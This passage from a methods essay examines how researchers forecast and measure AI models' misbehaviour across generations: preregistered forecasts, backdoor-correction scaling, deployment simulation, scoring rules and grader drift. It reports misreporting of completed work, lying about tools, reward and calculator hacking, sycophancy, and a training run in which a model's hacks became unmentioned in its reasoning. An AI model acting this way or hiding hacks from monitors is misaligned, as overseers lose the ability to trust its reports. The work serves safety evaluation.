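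Most of the forecasts name a model, give a range and state what would count as failure, but the ranges and failure conditions don't always match. The forecast for Claude Opus 4.8 is a score between 6.8 and 8.2 on advice restraint, and it fails above 8.5 or below 6.5, so a score of 8.3 would be neither a hit nor a failure. The forecast for GPT-5.5 is a score between 5.5 and 7.5, but it fails only above 7.5, so a score of 3 would be far outside the range without counting as a failure.

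Another forecast depends on how the developer trains the model. The predicted score is 5.0 to 7.0 if the developer keeps training for helpfulness in the same way, and 7.5 to 9.0 if it trains explicitly against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Outsiders usually don't know which the developer did, so a score in either range could count as a success.

The registration is an internal record. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't audit their timestamps, and they don't claim third-party registration. At least one target, GPT-5.5, was already available when they ran the study. They used it to play the user in their conversations but had not scored it as a model under test.

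The Opus forecast was based on an apparent fall of 0.63 points in advice restraint from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, but that comparison used only four shared scenarios. Before the forecast's target arrived, the team tested both models on the same 30 scenarios and found that Opus 4.7 scored 0.30 points higher. The team rightly kept the forecast as registered and explained the problem. But the forecast would now be correct only if restraint fell from Opus 4.7's score of 8.44, which would be a new drop rather than the continuing decline the team had in mind.

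Huang and colleagues do not score any of the 11 forecasts in the paper. They promise to report them all in the final version, which they expected between August and October 2026. Two forecasts already look doubtful on the paper's own figures. One is that DeepSeek-V4 will score lower than V3.2 on advice restraint, and the other is that GLM-5 will score lower than GLM-4.5 if its developer trained for helpfulness. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.30 higher than V3.2, and GLM-5 scored 1.66 higher than GLM-4.5-Air. Huang and colleagues don't treat these results as outcomes, and they may have other variants of the models in mind. They say they registered the forecasts before collecting any data on the target models. An outside timestamp would let readers check that these measurements came later.

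The team's earlier record is poor. Of ten hypotheses that it registered internally before scoring the relevant data, six failed, two succeeded, one partly succeeded and one is still open. Huang and colleagues argue that this record makes their procedure more credible than ten confirmations would. It is good evidence that they are honest about their failures. But a safety case also needs accurate forecasts, and the record is no evidence that their next one will be right.

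### Canale's preregistered measurements

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used public timestamps on OSF to study how the effort of correcting a model's bad tendencies grows with its size. The assumed law is

B(N) = a·N^α

N is the number of parameters, and B is the compute needed to reduce a tendency to a fixed target through corrective training. If α is below 1, B grows more slowly than N. The constant a sets the overall level of B.

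Canale's pilot used models from the Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each tendency, Canale trained a small add-on until the model met the target while losing no more than two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The registration included the protocol, code, data and decision rule. Under that rule, scaling helps only if the whole uncertainty interval for α lies below 0.9. Correction keeps pace with size if the whole interval lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and becomes a growing burden if it lies above 1.1. Any other result is undetermined.

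| Tendency | Target | Exponent α | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | At most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Choosing risky answers about power, wealth or survival | At most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | At most 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | At most 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
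| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | At most 10% | No estimate | None | Undetermined |

The largest model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, so an exponent of 0.48 means that correcting its risky answers takes about 11 times as much compute as correcting the smallest model's. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. At four of the five model sizes tested, the backdoor survived training on 4,096 examples that didn't include the trigger, so there were too few successes to estimate an exponent.

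The decision rule mattered most for agreement with the user's view, a form of sycophancy. The exponent for this behaviour was 0.89, just below 0.9, and someone who chose the rule after seeing the result could easily have reported it as favourable. The single registered run on the 72-billion-parameter model needed far more training than the trend suggested. Canale added two runs at that size, and both met the target much sooner. With them included, the exponent is 0.83 with an interval of 0.52 to 1.15, and the result is still undetermined. Canale lists the extra runs as a deviation from the plan and reports the results with and without them, so readers can judge whether the change was reasonable.

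Canale labels later checks as exploratory, including one that weakens a favourable result. Larger models gave fewer false answers even before correction, so they started closer to the 10% target. If the target is changed to halving each model's starting rate, the exponent for false answers rises to 0.57 and becomes undetermined.

A companion study shows the limits of outcome-blinding. Canale reanalysed public data on classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, and registered the analysis before examining any outcomes. The compute needed to bring attack success down to 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). Registration kept Canale from adjusting the analysis to fit the figures, but the original researchers had already published the finding that larger models need fewer examples to learn resistance, so the general direction was publicly known.

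None of this is quite the kind of forecast that a behavioural trend needs. Canale registered how to measure and classify the exponents but did not predict their values, and the pilot compared models of different sizes within one family. A later replication came closer. Before testing Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5, Canale registered what would count as replicating the results for false and risky answers. Both results replicated, with exponents of −0.53 and 0.30. But the result for risky answers depends on the smallest Qwen3 model. Without that model, the exponent is 0.85 with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.20, which is too wide to classify under the rule.

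The exponents also measure how much it takes to correct a tendency, which can change differently with model size than the tendency itself. Before any correction, agreement with the user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 96% in the largest, while the rate of risky answers hardly changed with size, staying between 37% and 48%. A safety case that relies on how often a model misbehaves therefore can't take its trend from Canale's exponents. Canale also makes no claim about current frontier models.

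### A forecasting test run by a regulator

Huang and colleagues chose their own tests, as did Canale. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an article for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes that a regulator could choose the test instead. Under a hypothetical licensing system, a developer would need approval before releasing a high-risk model. The developer would submit the model and its evaluation results, and the regulator would build a new set of evaluations of the same general kind but with more varied inputs. The regulator would then put the developer in a monitored environment where the developer couldn't run the new evaluations.

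The regulator describes the new evaluations in detail, and the developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each one. Someone then runs the evaluations, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions. If the developer does little better than chance, it probably doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer predicts better.

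Under the proposal, the developer can't choose easy questions, run the test first or hide a failure, as it could with self-registration. But its forecasts need to be judged against a better standard than chance. If a model misreports only 5% of its tasks, a developer can be right 95% of the time by always predicting that it won't. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. The control group could make the same prediction, so the developer would get no credit for it.

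Chan raises the objection that the regulator could just run the extra evaluations and look at the results. If the model behaves safely in all of them, it may not matter much that some results surprised the developer. The best answer is that no one can test every situation a model will meet after release, and a developer that predicts the new evaluations well has given some reason to trust its judgement about the untested situations. Developers may also all predict so badly, or so similarly, that the scores don't distinguish between them. Chan recommends that developers try the method internally to find out.

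A harder problem is that underestimating a dangerous capability, or overestimating a model's safety, can do more harm than the reverse. If the regulator punishes those errors more heavily, developers will learn to predict that their models are worse than they believe. A company that expects 15% misreporting could forecast 30% and never be penalised. Chan suggests either judging the reasoning behind each forecast or penalising developers that are consistently too pessimistic.

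The second remedy needs many forecasts. An honest forecaster whose errors are equally likely to be optimistic or pessimistic will be too pessimistic five times in a row about 3% of the time, and a developer may take years to produce five generations. It would be simpler to score both kinds of error equally and apply caution in the deployment decision. In the misreporting example, the regulator would reward the forecast closest to the measured rate, and could separately require that rate to be well below the 20% that human reviewers can handle.

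Chan's procedure holds out new evaluations of a model that already exists, so by itself it doesn't test a trend across model generations. A regulator could adapt it by collecting the forecast before the next model is ready and running the evaluations afterwards. The regulator would then have to keep the forecast, the tests and the scoring rule secure for months or years.

### How seismologists test forecasts

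Earthquake scientists have built institutions to test forecasts made before the outcome is known. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) began in California in 2007 and later ran testing centres on four continents. It grew out of a contest in which research teams gave the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 4.95 or more in each of 7,682 small areas in and around California. The forecasts covered 2006 to 2010, and the organisers fixed the region, the earthquake catalogue and the statistical tests in advance.

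For many later experiments, CSEP's centres asked teams to submit a program. A centre installed the program on its own computers, ran it as new data arrived and scored the forecasts against an agreed catalogue. The scientists who wrote the program couldn't adjust it after seeing a result or quietly withdraw a forecast that went badly. This is stronger than holding a sealed forecast, because it also fixes the method for making new predictions from old data.

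Even a well-run test can contain less evidence than its size suggests. Lee, Turcotte and colleagues reported in 2011 that 31 earthquakes large enough to count occurred in the region during the contest. One was a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in northern Mexico, and 16 others were connected with it. A forecast that did well or badly on these related earthquakes would have seemed to succeed or fail many separate times.

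An independent body could do much the same for misreporting. It would hold the tasks, the grader, and a program that takes the misreporting rates from the first four generations and returns a forecast of 15% for the fifth. When the fifth generation was ready, the body would run the tasks and publish the result next to the forecast.

The main difference from earthquake forecasting is that a developer can influence the outcome it forecasts. If it has registered a forecast of 15% for a behaviour and the rate is 25% in an early version, it can keep training until the rate comes down. Users benefit if the improvement is real, but the final 15% is then weak evidence about whether the trend would have held without that training. The custodian can make this harder by keeping its tasks away from the people who train the model, and by requiring the developer to disclose any training it did after filing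 the forecast to change the behaviour.

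## Scoring forecasts against simple alternatives

To judge a forecast, we need a measure of how close it came and a simple alternative to compare it with. Suppose the developer in the misreporting example tests its fifth generation, and the model misreports 32 of the 200 tasks, or 16%. The registered forecast was 15%, so it missed by one percentage point. Simply repeating the fourth generation's 18% would have required no theory and missed by only two points.

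### Direction and size of error

The crudest score records only whether the rate moved in the predicted direction. Here it fell, as predicted, but a fall to 17% or to 3% would have scored the same, and guessing by coin toss would get the direction right about half the time. Noise can also determine the direction, since two models with the same tendency to misreport will often differ by two percentage points on 200 tasks.

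Measuring the error in percentage points works for behaviours as common as this one, but it works badly for rare ones. If a developer forecasts one case per 100,000 replies and the real rate is 20, the error is only 0.019 percentage points, yet users meet the behaviour 20 times as often as the developer expected. Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI team that forecast misbehaviour in ChatGPT, therefore use the symmetric multiplicative error. For two rates r₁ and r₂ it is

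max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 10 per 100,000 scores 2 whether the real rate is 20 or 5. To avoid dividing by zero, the team replaces each raw rate K/N (K cases in N replies) with (K + ½)/(N + 1). A rate of zero cases in 200,000 replies then becomes 0.25 per 100,000.

The multiplicative error ignores how much data lies behind a result. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes it into account, by measuring how surprising the result is if the forecast rate p is right:

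NLL = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The log score is calculated like a language model's loss, but over yes-or-no outcomes instead of tokens, and lower is better. For 32 misreports in 200 tasks, the forecast of 15% scores 0.4401 and the previous rate of 18% scores 0.4411. The result was therefore only about 1.2 times as probable under a true rate of 15% as under 18% (the exponential of 200 times the difference in scores). The developer's forecast was twice as close in percentage points, but the result is only weak evidence for it over "no change". The result is stronger evidence against the parabola's forecast of 22%, under which it was about one-ninth as probable as under 15%.

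Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the rate it expects. A regulator that scored forecasts with NLL would give a company that expects 15% no reason to forecast a cautious 30%.

### Calibration and intervals

Forecasts are calibrated if they match what happens over many cases. Single-number forecasts should not be consistently too high or too low, and about 90% of a forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the result. The proportion of intervals that contain the result is called coverage.

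Coverage alone is easy to achieve, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the result. The interval score therefore adds the interval's width to a penalty for missing, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside. The developer registered 10% to 20%, which scores 10 points for a result of 16%, while an interval of 0% to 40% scores 40. If the result had been 22%, the developer's interval would have scored 10 + 20 × 2 = 50, which is worse than the wider interval's 40.

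Coverage also takes many forecasts to check. If an overconfident developer's "90%" intervals contain the result only 70% of the time, all of its first five intervals will still succeed about 17% of the time, compared with 59% for a well-calibrated developer. With 20 independent intervals, the overconfident developer will get 18 or more right only about 4% of the time. Few developers have produced 20 generations of models, so they will usually have to justify a 90% interval for the next model in a safety case by some means other than past coverage.

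### The forecast of no change

The previous-rate baseline predicts that the next model will behave exactly as the last one did. Weather forecasters call the same idea persistence, meaning that tomorrow will be like today. The baseline takes no effort and no understanding of why models behave as they do, so a developer whose forecasts can't beat it has not shown that it understands their behaviour.

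Correlations can hide this failure. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, but it is high partly because some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others. Anyone who knows which ones are common will get a high correlation. On the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the team's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, and copying the previous model's rates gives about 0.87. Both methods have a median multiplicative error of about 1.5.

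If a developer's trend is flat, its forecast is the same as the "no change" baseline and can't be expected to beat it. The forecast can still earn credit if the rate stays the same even though the next model differs in a way that gave people a serious reason to expect a change, such as much more training on coding tasks.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

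1. The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model and cuts each one off just after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the team does not yet track.
4. The team freezes a grader for each behaviour, which is a set of instructions to another model, GPT-5 Thinking. The share of replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast.
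5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

The forecasts for ChatGPT used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

The method runs the new model itself, so it tests whether a measurement made before release carries over to real use, rather than extrapolating a trend across generations. That should be easier than forecasting from earlier models alone, because the forecaster can observe how the new model behaves. If the simulation has trouble beating a forecast of "no change", there is little reason to expect that a curve drawn through four earlier models would beat it easily.

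### Three registered hypotheses about GPT-5.4

The main test covered 20 behaviours, of which 11 were kinds of disallowed content and nine were forms of misalignment, such as lying about the use of tools. The team registered three hypotheses on OSF:

- The simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than the previous-rate baseline.
- They would be more accurate than forecasts from OpenAI's older tests, called Challenging Prompts, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests covered nine of the 20 behaviours.
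- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic.

For the first two hypotheses, the team compared average NLL across behaviours and used a sign-flip test. If neither forecast is better, the difference in NLL for each behaviour is equally likely to favour either one. Nine behaviours give 512 ways to assign the signs, and p is the share of these that favour the simulation at least as strongly as the observed result.

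The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were outcome-blinded, but the model was already in use. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the baseline figures.

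| Forecasts | Against the previous rate (20 behaviours) | Against the older tests (9 behaviours) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better on 11, p = 0.64 | Better on 7, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | Better on 12, p = 0.20 | Better on 8, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes known | Better on 11, p = 0.6567 | Better on 6, p = 0.0469 |

The final comparison does not support the claim that simulation beats the previous-rate baseline. Simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It narrowly beat the older tests, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because they corrected the older tests' forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts made before release did not convincingly beat either the baseline or the older tests.

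One of the mistakes was a copying error in which the team entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, so the error made the previous-rate baseline look far worse than it was. Correcting this number alone turned the simulation's small average advantage into a small disadvantage. The team deserves credit for publishing all three versions, and the error is a good reason to register the baseline's numbers as carefully as the forecast's.

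The average was so fragile because NLL gives common behaviours more weight. The forecast for extremist content was too low by a factor of 3.5 and the forecast for harassment by a factor of only 1.7, but the harassment error raised the NLL about three times as much because harassment was 14 times as common. Most users of a safety case would weight behaviours by the harm they do. Neither NLL nor the multiplicative error does this, so the developer would have to register its own weights.

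An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, which is consistent with the third hypothesis. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times in that sample, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion also assumes that the audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times, and the evidence for this is thin. In a retrospective check, the audit would have caught calculator hacking (passing off a browser calculation as a search), but that behaviour was relatively common. OpenAI says in its summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and many of the harms that most worry safety engineers would be rarer than that.

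### Large changes and small ones

The averages hide the rates for individual behaviours. This selection gives those rates in cases per 100,000 replies, followed by the multiplicative error of each forecast.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Simulation's error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
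| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools, where the rate tripled and the team forecast it almost exactly. It did worst on calculator hacking, where copying GPT-5.2's rate would have been much closer. The rate of misrepresenting completed work, the behaviour most like misreporting in the running example, barely changed. The simulation did well on it, but no method could have done much better than predicting no change.

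Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better against the previous-rate baseline when behaviour changed more. It had a lower multiplicative error than the baseline for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. These counts are descriptive and were not among the registered tests. They also group the behaviours by outcome, which biases the comparison against the baseline in the first group and in its favour in the second. Because the baseline predicts no change, it must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second.

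Someone deciding whether to release a model has the forecasts but not the outcomes, so it's useful to sort the behaviours by forecast. For eight behaviours, the simulation's forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecast was more accurate than assuming no change for four of them (lying about tools, needless confirmation, violent wrongdoing and signs of evaluation awareness) and less accurate for the other four (harassment, fabricated facts, calculator hacking and claims of real-world experience). When the simulation forecast a large change, then, relying on it was about as likely to reduce accuracy as to improve it.

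The headline figure for direction pools several models. Among large changes in behaviours that the older tests also covered, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the older tests in seven. Only four of these cases come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while the older tests got two. The other nine come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for which the team made its forecasts retrospectively. Three of the older tests' six misses were ties on extremist content, where those tests had found no unsafe replies from either model. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the older tests in seven. If we include the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

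Even a score of 12 out of 13 should be compared with that of a simple rule. For eight of these large changes, those in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the published rates also show which way the behaviour had moved one model earlier. The behaviour reversed direction in seven of the eight, so always predicting a reversal would have got seven right, as many as the simulation did. This rule deserves little trust, because such patterns are easy to find once the results are in. But predicting that each behaviour would keep moving the same way would have been right for only one of the eight, which is a bad sign for extrapolating trends in these rates.

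When behaviour is stable, a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat, so even many accurate forecasts of stable behaviour are little evidence of whether a developer would predict a change. The informative tests are the cases where behaviour changed. Developers can't choose those cases in advance, but they can register which behaviours they expect to change and by how much. They should then score those forecasts separately, along with any large changes they failed to predict. In the misreporting example, predicting the fall from 60% to 36.5% would have been a much better test than predicting the fall from 18% to 15%.

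### Where the errors came from

A simulated rate can be wrong because the replay differs from real use or because users bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Any gap between that replay and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the replay. They then compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replay of the older GPT-5.2 conversations to measure how much the change in conversations mattered.

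Most of the largest errors came from the replay. The team estimates that with a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. It suspects the main cause was a difference between the software pipeline that generated the simulated replies and ChatGPT's, and it has since fixed this. Tool use is harder to replay accurately because web pages and files change between the original conversation and the replay, and a model that gets a different search result may behave differently.

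The team tested this explanation with a direct comparison, so it is convincing as a diagnosis. It is a weaker defence of the method, because the team could make this comparison for GPT-5.4 only after release, and a developer has to rely on the forecast when deciding whether to release a model.

A consistent bias in the replay also helps explain why the "no change" forecast so often scored better for stable behaviours. For harassment, the simulated rates were almost the same, at 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0, so a forecast of 36.5 looked like a large fall. Comparing one simulation with another removes much of this bias, and the team's direction results already rely on such comparisons.

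Rates also drift while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical behaviour varied more between weeks with the same model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The "previous rate" depends on which weeks the developer averages, so the developer should register those weeks too. Williams and colleagues think that replaying only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

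Outsiders can run a rougher version of the simulation without OpenAI's private data. The team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using WildChat, the team correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. This is better than chance but would give an auditor only a weak check on a developer's figures.

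### New patients and new models

Medicine has long experience with forecasts that work where researchers developed them and fail elsewhere. A clinical prediction model is a formula that uses facts about a patient, such as age and test results, to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death within a month. The TRIPOD guidelines, first published in 2015, list what researchers should report when they develop or test such a model, including its discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model separates patients who go on to die from those who survive, and calibration is how closely its predicted risks match observed death rates.

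A formula that predicts patients' risk of death can have good discrimination but poor calibration. Suppose researchers develop one at a specialist hospital and apply it to 1,000 patients at a local hospital. It predicts an average risk of 20%, but only 100 patients die. The formula may still rank the patients correctly from highest to lowest risk, but the predicted risks are on average twice as high as they should be, and a doctor who treats everyone above 15% will treat many people who don't need it. Perhaps the specialist hospital's patients were sicker in ways that the formula does not record. The original data would not have revealed the problem, so researchers carry out external validation, in which they test the formula on patients from another hospital or a later period.

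Halving every predicted risk would correct the average prediction at the local hospital. The researchers would then need to test the corrected formula on another group of patients, because they would have used this group to correct it.

Applying a behavioural forecast to a new model is like applying a prediction formula at a new hospital. The correlation of 0.91 is closer to a measure of discrimination, since it shows that the simulation separates common behaviours from rare ones. A safety case with a limit of 20% depends on calibration, and predicted rates that were right for one model can be wrong by a constant factor for the next. Like the corrected formula, OpenAI's repaired simulation needs a fresh test, in this case on new models.

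In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break the company's harassment policy, and warned that the method was experimental and sometimes significantly biased. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and predicted that Sol would produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall but 40% more sexual content. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and found a median error of 1.2, which suggests that the replay has improved. A developer can run this check before releasing the next model, but it leaves out any error from changes in what users ask.

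OpenAI has extended the method to coding agents, using another model to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues showed a judge pairs of real and simulated sessions. After they gave the simulating model more information, the judge picked the simulated session as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The judge picked Astra's simulated session as real 42.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% in the earlier test. The results support a relative forecast that Astra should receive about half as many serious flags as Sol on similar work. The gap is too large to be chance, but with so few flags, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

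A forecast adds to a developer's record only if someone scores it. OpenAI concluded that it could not fairly validate its April forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed its simulation so much that the new measurements of real use were not comparable with the old estimates. It said that being able to validate such forecasts would be a priority for future system cards.

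## Keeping the measuring instrument the same across models

Any behavioural trend can run into the problem OpenAI had with its April forecasts. A developer that measures each model generation with the best test available at the time will end up with good measurements that don't form a single series.

### How a new grader can reverse a trend

The misreporting example has so far assumed a perfect grader. Suppose instead that the grader used on the first four generations catches 90% of misreports and wrongly flags 5% of honest summaries. If the fourth generation really misreports 30 of its 200 tasks, or 15%, the grader catches 27 of those and wrongly flags about nine honest summaries. That makes 36 flagged tasks, the 18% in the developer's records.

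The developer then switches to a more cautious grader, which catches 70% of misreports and wrongly flags 1% of honest summaries. The fifth generation is worse than the fourth and misreports 44 tasks, or 22%. The new grader catches about 31 of these and wrongly flags one or two honest summaries, so it flags 32 in total, or 16%.

| | Real rate | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 4 | 15% | 18% | 11% |
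| Generation 5 | 22% | 24% | 16% |

If the developer had used either grader on both models, it would have measured a rise in misreporting of five or six points. Because it switched graders, it sees a fall from 18% to 16%, close to its forecast of 15%, and approves a model that is over the 20% limit. Switching graders can also create a false trend. If both generations really misreported 15% of their tasks, the measured rate would fall from 18% to 11%.

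The arithmetic can be reversed. If a grader catches a share s of misreports and wrongly flags a share f of honest summaries, a real rate p produces a measured rate m:

m = s·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (m − f)/(s − f)

For the fifth generation, this gives (0.16 − 0.01)/(0.70 − 0.01), or about 22%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The correction works only if the developer knows s and f, which may differ between models.

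### Measurement invariance

In psychology, a test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of a trait get the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. A depression questionnaire that asks about tiredness may lack invariance for night-shift workers, who can be tired without being depressed. For a behavioural trend, the groups are model generations, so two models that misreport equally often should get the same expected score even if they come from different generations.

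An invariant instrument can still be inaccurate. The old grader gives 18% when the real rate is 15%, but if it makes the same error for every model, its results still show whether the rate rose or fell.

An instrument can measure two models differently even if it hasn't changed. Suppose the developer keeps the old grader, but the fifth generation writes such polished summaries that the grader catches only 60% of its misreports. The measured misreporting rate will be about 17% when the true rate is 22%. The record will again show a small fall although the true rate rose, even though every file is identical to the one used on the fourth generation.

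Developers can look for this problem with anchor cases, which are summaries that people have already checked against the task logs. The anchors have to include summaries by the newest model. If the grader catches 45 of 50 known misreports by the fourth generation and only 30 of 50 by the fifth, the gap is very unlikely to be chance, and the developer should correct each model's rate separately. People have to find the known misreports by reading a random sample of summaries, including ones the grader passed, because reading only the flagged ones would not show them what the grader missed.

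Invariance is also different from construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate construct validity with two versions of one situation. In a typical questionnaire, the model reads a short paragraph saying that its developer will replace it tomorrow, then answers whether it would copy itself. An agent at work would have to pick up the same fact from an email about a software update, mixed in with lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. The questionnaire could give perfectly comparable scores for five generations of models and still reveal little about what any of them would do at work.

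### Changed prompts, tools and graders

A small change to the instructions can look like a change in the model. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of test scenarios across 23 models. Instructions to act independently, or to avoid doing things people would disapprove of, were among the largest influences on bad behaviour. If a developer adds a line like that to its standard prompt between generations, any change it measures may be due to the line rather than the model.

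Tools matter for the same reason. If the fourth generation had to run tests by hand and the fifth has software that runs them automatically, the fifth will have fewer failures to leave out of its summaries. The developer can check for this by rerunning the old model with the new prompt and tools. If generation 4 scored 18% originally but scores 12% in the new set-up, and generation 5 scores 11%, most of the fall came from the set-up. A shift of two or three points could be chance on 200 tasks, so the developer should run each task several times.

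Checking a replacement grader takes less work, because the developer can reuse saved transcripts instead of running the old models again. The developer gives both graders the same transcripts from every model generation and asks people to settle the cases where the graders disagree. This has to be done while the old grader still works. If the grader is a commercial AI model, its provider may update or withdraw it, and the saved grading instructions won't be enough to recreate it.

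A developer can keep every instrument fixed and still choose which earlier model to compare against. Google's safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon sometimes compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that the choice seems designed to let Argon win every time, most clearly on sycophancy. A table of every measure for every earlier model would prevent this.

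### Leaked tasks and scores near zero

Test tasks leak when the tasks or discussions of them end up in a later model's training data. The model may then do well because it has seen the task before. Järviniemi and colleagues published their code and transcripts, which lets others check the work but also lets anyone collect the material as training data.

Several well-known alignment tests tell the model to put its reasoning inside a tag labelled "scratchpad reasoning", and some researchers suspected that models had learned to behave differently when they saw it. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested for this and found a small effect in the most capable quarter of their models.

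Sealed tasks offer some protection. The developer could write 400 tasks together, divide them at random, publish half and keep the rest secret, so that the two halves should be equally hard. If the fifth generation misreports 10% of the published tasks and 19% of the sealed ones, while the fourth misreported both at the same rate, the published tasks have probably leaked into the fifth generation's training data.

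Low scores cause a different problem, and models already score low on some behaviours. The security company Gray Swan tests for reward hacking, which means passing the check that earns a reward without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra did this at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%.

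Low misreporting rates are good for users but make further trends hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30%, a developer needs about 40 independent runs of each model. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 0.8% to 0.4%, it needs about 5,800. False alarms also start to outnumber correct flags. If a model misreports 0.5% of its tasks, the old grader, which wrongly flags 5% of honest summaries, will flag about 5.4% of all tasks, and more than nine in ten of those flags will be false alarms.

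At these rates people should check every flag, since there will be few real ones. The developer can also add harder tasks that tempt models more strongly. But this changes the instrument, so the developer must run the old models on the harder tasks too.

### Training against the test

If a developer trains a model to do well on the test, the score can improve more than the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines an unusually clear case, a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning and was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

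Over the course of the run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. Anyone who measured hacking only by reading the reasoning would have reported great progress. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, these unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

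Google also looked at a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning from the training process. The model kept talking about hacking at roughly the same rate throughout that run, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the report, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors so that a model's reasoning stays useful for spotting misalignment.

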